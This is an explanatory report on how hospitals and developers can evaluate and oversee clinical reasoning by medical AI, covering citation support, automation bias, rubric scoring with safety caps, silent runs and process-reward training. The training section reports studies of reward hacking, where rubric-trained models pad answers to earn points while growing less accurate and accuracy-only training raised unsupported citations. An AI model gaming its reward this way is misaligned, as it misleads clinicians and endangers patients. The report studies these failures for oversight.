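Links to sources are the most obvious way to make medical claims checkable, but the source has to support the claim. Wu, Wu and colleagues, who also built MedCaseReasoning, tested this in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025). Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements were unsupported by the sources it cited, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may cite better. A reader who sees a reference but doesn't open it may still become more confident in the claim without good reason.

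Software can check some of what the AI writes against the patient's record. Chung and colleagues' *VeriFact* (2025) splits AI-written clinical text into single statements and searches the record for support for each one. Its verdicts matched clinicians' up to 92.7% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time. A hospital could use a tool like this to highlight unsupported statements for doctors to check first. Neither this study nor the one on citations tested whether doctors then made better decisions.

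Checking facts also misses two kinds of error. One is a weak inference from a correct finding. A model might write that embolism is unlikely because the woman's calves are not swollen, and link to the examination. The link would confirm the finding but not the inference. A guideline on diagnosing embolism would help more. The other error is omission. A response can't link to a finding it leaves out. The FDA's advice to flag missing information helps when the record has a gap, but not when the model had the date of the operation and didn't use it. A list of the findings that count against the diagnosis might help, and researchers could test one in the same kind of trial.

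### Time, experience and loss of skill

The FDA's concern about urgency has some support, though the evidence is thin. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

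Experience helps more clearly, but not enough. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. These are the shares they classified correctly:

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
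| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so looking only at those cases would suggest that experience hardly mattered. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they still got most of the mammograms wrong.

Using AI may also weaken the skill that clinicians need to catch its errors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the centres began using AI for some patients, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so changes in patients or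 workload could explain part of the fall. Spotting growths on a screen is also a different skill from weighing a patient's history. The loss may be smaller for doctors who make their own diagnosis before they read the AI's.

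## How could these methods be combined to oversee medical AI?

Clinicians often accept wrong advice, so a hospital can't leave all the checking to them. It has to test an AI system before clinicians use it and keep testing it afterwards. No single method is enough. For example, a script concordance test can't show that a model never asks about recent surgery, and R-IDEA can't show that a diagnosis came from a hint in a referral letter.

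### Six dimensions of reasoning

Jiang and colleagues review existing rubrics and benchmarks, divide clinical reasoning into six dimensions, and name the best available instruments for each. These instruments include HealthBench, which scores answers in health conversations against physician-written criteria, and TIMER-Eval, which asks questions that require information from several dates in a long patient record.

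| Dimension | Best available instruments | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Problem representation | IDEA, R-IDEA, Assessment of Reasoning Tool | Little evidence of reliability on AI text |
| Differential and management reasoning | HealthBench, MedR-Bench, ER-Reason, Brodeur and colleagues' experiments | Matching a reference answer doesn't show what caused the model's answer |
| Reasoning over time | TIMER-Eval | Doesn't test whether a later record replaces an earlier one |
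| Counterfactual reasoning | MamaBench | One specialty and short paired cases |
| Calibrated uncertainty | Du and colleagues' benchmark, script concordance items | No rubric for doubt that should change as records accumulate |
| Faithfulness | Afolabi and colleagues' deletion test | Multiple-choice questions only |

Jiang and colleagues found no instrument that covers all six. One person screened the papers and kept no complete search log, so the search may have missed some. The finding also depends on a demanding definition, in which the reasoner works through a long record of many documents.

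The gap in reasoning over time is easy to overlook. Suppose a radiologist reports no clot on the woman's scan, and a colleague corrects the report the next morning. An AI summary that lists both reports in the right order is still dangerous if it presents them as two opinions of equal standing.

Jiang and colleagues make five recommendations for anyone building a combined instrument.

- Turn each quality into yes-or-no items for automated scoring. In one study they cite, this raised agreement among 12 AI judges by 0.45, though that figure isn't corrected for chance.
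- Score completeness and correctness separately, because a response can cover everything on a checklist and still be wrong.
- Decide in advance which items each case requires, allows or prohibits, weight them by clinical importance, and don't let other items make up for a safety-critical omission.
- Report chance-corrected agreement, and check whether the judge favours an answer because of its position.
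- Check that the response keeps events in order and treats the right entry as current.

They would leave faithfulness out of the score and test it separately.

Jiang and colleagues' own rubric has seven domains instead of six: factual accuracy, the reasoning process, diagnosis, reasoning over time, uncertainty, safety and communication. Raters score each domain from 1 to 5, and the yes-or-no version is still to come. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether raters agree when they use the rubric, whether it measures what it should, or whether it helps in practice. They suggest a pilot on 10 to 20 vignettes.

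One of their rules already looks useful. If a model never asks about recent surgery, it loses marks for gathering information but not for omitting the surgery from its summary, because it can't summarise a fact it never had. An evaluator can then tell which of the two skills is weak.

These dimensions suit a system that writes answers. For agents, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues proposed in PLOS Medicine in July 2026 that evaluators judge the whole sequence of actions. Evaluators would ask whether each action made sense at that point, whether the agent avoided unsafe steps such as starting a treatment before checking for contraindications, and whether it avoided unnecessary tests and costs. Several sequences can be safe, so a panel would define an acceptable range for each case. For the woman, starting with either a D-dimer or a scan might be acceptable, but giving an anticoagulant before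 anyone has looked at her wound would not. Someone still has to build these benchmarks, and Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues expect the work to be expensive.

### Why a missed safety check should cap the score

Suppose a hospital scores two AI plans for the woman on six weighted criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the wound for bleeding before giving an anticoagulant | 5 | No | Yes |
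| Orders an urgent scan | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Ranks embolism first | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a reason against pneumonia | 3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the sudden onset | 2 | Yes | No |
| Uses clear headings | 1 | Yes | No |

The usual score is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

Plan A: 15 / 20 = 75%

Plan B: 14 / 20 = 70%

Plan A wins, although it could make the woman bleed. Now suppose that missing a safety-critical item limits the score to 40%:

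Plan A: the lower of 75% and 40% = 40%

Plan B: 70%

Raising the wound check's weight to 10 would also put Plan B ahead here, by 76% to 60%. But if the rubric also had 10 points of minor items that only Plan A met, Plan A would lead again, by 71% to 54%. In a long enough rubric, minor items can outweigh any fixed penalty, whereas a cap works at any length. The hospital should also count the capped cases, because one capped case in 100 barely changes the average.

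*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) gives some idea of how often models miss critical items. Clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios with 184 criteria, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), and scored responses from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. All three missed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria. In one scenario, no model recognised that a painkiller, a diuretic and a blood-pressure drug had together injured the patient's kidneys.

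The results don't quite support Ismail and colleagues' description of this as an inversion of clinical priority. The models did better only on the trivial criteria, of which there were just ten, and did no better on criteria of middling weight (24% to 45%) than on critical ones. The team also kept only scenarios on which the models averaged below 60%. Critical criteria carry 540 of the 768 available points, so a scenario could hardly qualify unless the models missed many of them. One obstetric scenario accounts for 33 of the 55 shared misses. Without it, all three models missed the same 22 of the remaining 70 critical criteria (31%), which is still a lot.

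The study also shows that weighting alone made little difference to the overall score. Across all five scenarios, Claude met 45% of the criteria by simple count and 43% by weight. A hospital that looked only at the weighted total would not have learned that critical items were missing.

Caps have costs too. The 40% limit is arbitrary, and a cap magnifies marking mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks a met criterion as missed 5% of the time, a perfect response with five safety-critical criteria has a 23% chance of a cap:

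1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23

Physicians should therefore confirm every cap. Not every heavily weighted item deserves one. In the obstetric scenario, the models ruled out the drug labetalol because the patient had asthma, when the rubric called for weighing its risks against its benefits. That is poor reasoning, but it is less clearly dangerous than giving an anticoagulant to someone who is bleeding.

Jiang and colleagues' rubric mostly avoids choosing a limit for scores. Raters flag safety-critical errors separately from the score, using a list that the case's writers prepared beforehand. The only exception is a missed essential question, which limits the information-seeking mark to 2 out of 5. If a response has no flag, a hospital knows only that it contained none of the listed errors.

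Someone independent has to draw up that list. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians set weights by how much harm an error could do, and anyone with a direct conflict of interest took no part in the final rulings on the affected criteria. A hospital could apply the same rule to physicians with ties to the vendor.

### A three-stage programme for a hospital

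The programme below is a proposal, and its thresholds are illustrative. Researchers and hospitals have tried some of its parts.

The first stage is testing before purchase, on written and simulated cases. Each question needs its own method.

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Does the system weigh findings sensibly? | Script concordance items scored against a human panel |
| Does it change its answer only when it should? | Paired cases with either a decisive or an irrelevant change |
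| Does it ask for what it needs? | Interactive cases scored on the decisive steps |
| Is its written reasoning sound? | R-IDEA, plus an item on whether each reason is true and relevant |

Researchers have tried versions of all four methods on language models, but the proposal here is to combine them when a hospital decides whether to buy a system. The hospital's own physicians would write or approve the cases and confirm every safety flag. An AI judge could mark the rest once the physicians had checked a sample of its marks. The hospital might refuse to buy if the system makes a listed safety-critical error that recurs when the case is rerun. It might also refuse if irrelevant changes to the cases alter clearly more diagnoses than rerunning the same cases unchanged. Passing would prove much less than failing, since a system that misses none of 60 emergencies could still have a miss rate of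 about 5%.

The second stage is a silent run, in which the system works on current patients' records but the staff treating them don't see its output. This tests whether the system can handle the hospital's own patients and record-keeping, including corrected reports and out-of-date drug lists. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* warns that agents trained on data from particular institutions may fail unexpectedly elsewhere.

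Two physicians would score each sampled case without knowing the outcome, and others would later establish the right diagnosis. The sample should include every case in which the system and the treating doctor disagreed about a dangerous condition, and a random selection of the rest. The hospital would stop if the system missed more dangerous conditions than its doctors did, or if it did much worse than in the first stage. The hospital would also need a rule for cases where the system spots a clot that the doctors missed, because a reviewer who sees this can't stay silent.

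Hospitals have tried silent runs with simpler software. In 2022 Kwong and colleagues described one for a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model's performance fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent run. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the team corrected for these differences, performance recovered to at least 0.85. Brodeur and colleagues' test of o1 on 76 emergency patients resembled a small silent run of a language model, but it measured diagnoses, not reasoning.

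A silent run can't show how doctors react to the advice. When an agent proposes a question or a test, a silent run also can't show what would have followed, so reviewers can judge only whether the request was sensible.

The third stage is reviewing sampled cases once doctors use the system, mainly to see whether they catch bad advice. In a sample of cases, doctors could record their own diagnosis before seeing the system's, and reviewers could count how often doctors switched from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Physicians from another department would do the scoring, and two of them would read the same tenth of the cases to measure agreement.

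Random sampling can easily miss rare faults. A sample of 60 cases will probably include a fault that occurs in one case in 20, but has only a 26% chance of including one that occurs in one in 200. Reviewers should therefore also read cases in which the patient came back unexpectedly or the doctor overrode the advice. These should be mixed with ordinary cases, with the outcomes hidden from reviewers to avoid hindsight bias.

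The hospital would suspend the system for the patients concerned if a safety-critical error reached one of them, and would resume using it only once reviewers understood the cause. It would withdraw the system if doctors switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. As a precedent, the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated a sepsis prediction model in April 2020, after the pandemic changed its mix of patients and the model's alerts began to fire spuriously. Staff could see that problem in the number of alarms, but faulty reasoning in a fluent paragraph would be harder to notice.

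When the vendor updates the model, the hospital should repeat the whole first stage, partly with new cases. It should also run the stored records from the silent run through the old and new versions and compare the outputs case by case. If the update changes which records the system reads or which tools it can use, the hospital needs to do a new silent run. The third stage then restarts at its original sampling rate. The hospital can keep the human panel's answers unless medical guidelines have changed.

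All this needs a contract requiring the vendor to announce updates and keep the old version available during the comparison. To detect unannounced changes, the hospital could rerun a small fixed set of cases every week and investigate if the answers shift by more than their usual variation.

### When a process score becomes a training target

Developers can use these scores to train a model as well as to test it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes answers like the better-rewarded ones more likely. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes outcome reward models, which give the whole output one score, from process reward models, which score each reasoning step. In the woman's case, a process reward model might reward "sudden onset after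 surgery suggests a clot" and penalise "sharp pain rules out a heart attack", even if the final diagnosis is right. *MAPLE* (2026) rates a chain of reasoning by its worst step, the same logic as a safety cap.

One reason to reward more than the answer is that a model can become more accurate while supporting fewer of its claims. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, trained a small model to search medical sources and justify its answers with citations. When they rewarded only right answers, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no citation, or with one that didn't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. They then gave credit for a right answer only if each claim's own citation supported it. The share of unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%.

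Accuracy hardly changed between the two kinds of reward, so the second seems to have mainly improved the write-up. That is still valuable, because a doctor can check a claim that is supported by a source. But the model could be producing an answer from memory and then finding sources that fit it. Chen and colleagues' tests can't rule this out, because they measure whether sources support the claims, which is also what the training rewarded.

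Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *FaithMed* that rewarding steps can improve the reasoning itself. With clinicians' help, they wrote 15 yes-or-no criteria covering how a model frames a question, finds evidence, appraises it, applies it to the patient and reviews its decision. A language model judged each step only on the relevant criteria. Rewarding steps this way raised two small models' accuracy on seven medical tests by an average of 5.8 points compared with rewarding answers alone. A single process score for the whole chain of reasoning gave almost no gain, probably because early steps gained or lost reward for what happened later.

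Better writing alone wouldn't produce more right answers, so something in the models' search or reasoning must have improved. But in the larger of the two models, more than half of the gain came from one test of medical calculations. Both models still scored below 20 out of 100 for reviewing their own decisions.

Training on a rubric for the whole answer can make answers worse. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical questions with detailed rubrics and a strong AI judge. Three frontier models then compared its answers with those of the original model. The three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much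 longer.

The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out, so a model can earn most of the points by adding material. R-IDEA also gives points only for what a note contains, so a model trained on it would probably learn to do the same. The judges in this study were language models. Physicians might have preferred the longer answers more often, but they would be unlikely to welcome the extra errors.

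The problem was worse with a weaker judge. When GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards, the three frontier models unanimously rejected 39% of the trained model's newly credited criteria at first and 65% by the end of training. A common error was giving full credit when the answer met only half of a two-part criterion.

Judges that score single steps also miss some errors. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to plant errors in medical reasoning and had 86 physicians review the results. A model trained to find such errors missed nearly half of the cases where the reasoning skipped a necessary earlier step, and about a third of those where it left out a safety check. Omissions are hard for a step-by-step judge to catch because there is no faulty step to mark. If a developer used this model to give rewards, reasoning that left out the wound check could often earn the full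 reward.

So step rewards can improve reasoning in small models, but a higher process score is not evidence of that improvement. None of these experiments tested whether removing a decisive finding from a case changed the trained model's diagnosis. Developers could also train on paired cases, rewarding the model only when it gets both right. Better wording alone would not earn that reward, although the model could still learn the quirks of whoever wrote the pairs.

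A hospital should ask the vendor which rubrics and benchmarks it used in training, and give little weight to high scores on them. The hospital should also keep at least one kind of test that the vendor doesn't know about.

### Leaked cases and physicians' time

A model can also do well on a test because the questions were in its training data. Developers try to prevent this by searching that data for test items. Zhang and colleagues, for example, looked for 16-word sequences that appeared in both, a method that catches copies of a case but not paraphrases.

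Private cases can leak as well. Each time a hospital sends a case to a model on the vendor's computers, the vendor receives a copy, so the contract should forbid storing it or training on it. The hospital can also save some unused cases for testing later updates. To look for a leak, it could compare the model's results on old cases with its results on new ones that physicians find equally hard. It could also test the model on altered versions of the old cases.

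New cases and careful scoring both take physicians' time. Suppose two physicians spend 15 minutes each on every case, with 100 cases before purchase and 300 in the silent run:

100 × 2 × 0.25 = 50 hours

300 × 2 × 0.25 = 150 hours

Once the AI is in use, reviewing 60 cases a month, mostly with one physician per case, adds about 200 hours a year. This excludes the time needed to write the cases. Each update to the AI adds another 50 hours if physicians repeat all of the first-stage scoring.

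AI judges could reduce this. In Ismail and colleagues' study, three AI judges matched the clinicians' verdicts on 93% to 95% of criteria, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.85 to 0.89 if the judges and clinicians passed about the same share of criteria. True agreement may be lower, because clinicians reconsidered their verdict whenever at least two judges disagreed with it. It would be sensible for AI judges to score the minor items and physicians to score the safety-critical ones. After an update, physicians could read only the cases in which the diagnosis or plan had changed, plus a random sample of the others.

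Removing physicians entirely would save money but make the oversight less accurate. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, training a model on labels that physicians had reviewed cut its false alarms on correct reasoning from 5.6% to 2.1%, and the model also found more of the errors. Hospitals could share the cost of physician review by pooling their cases, but each hospital that sends the pooled cases to a vendor makes a leak more likely. They would do better to share scoring keys for some cases and each keep other cases private.
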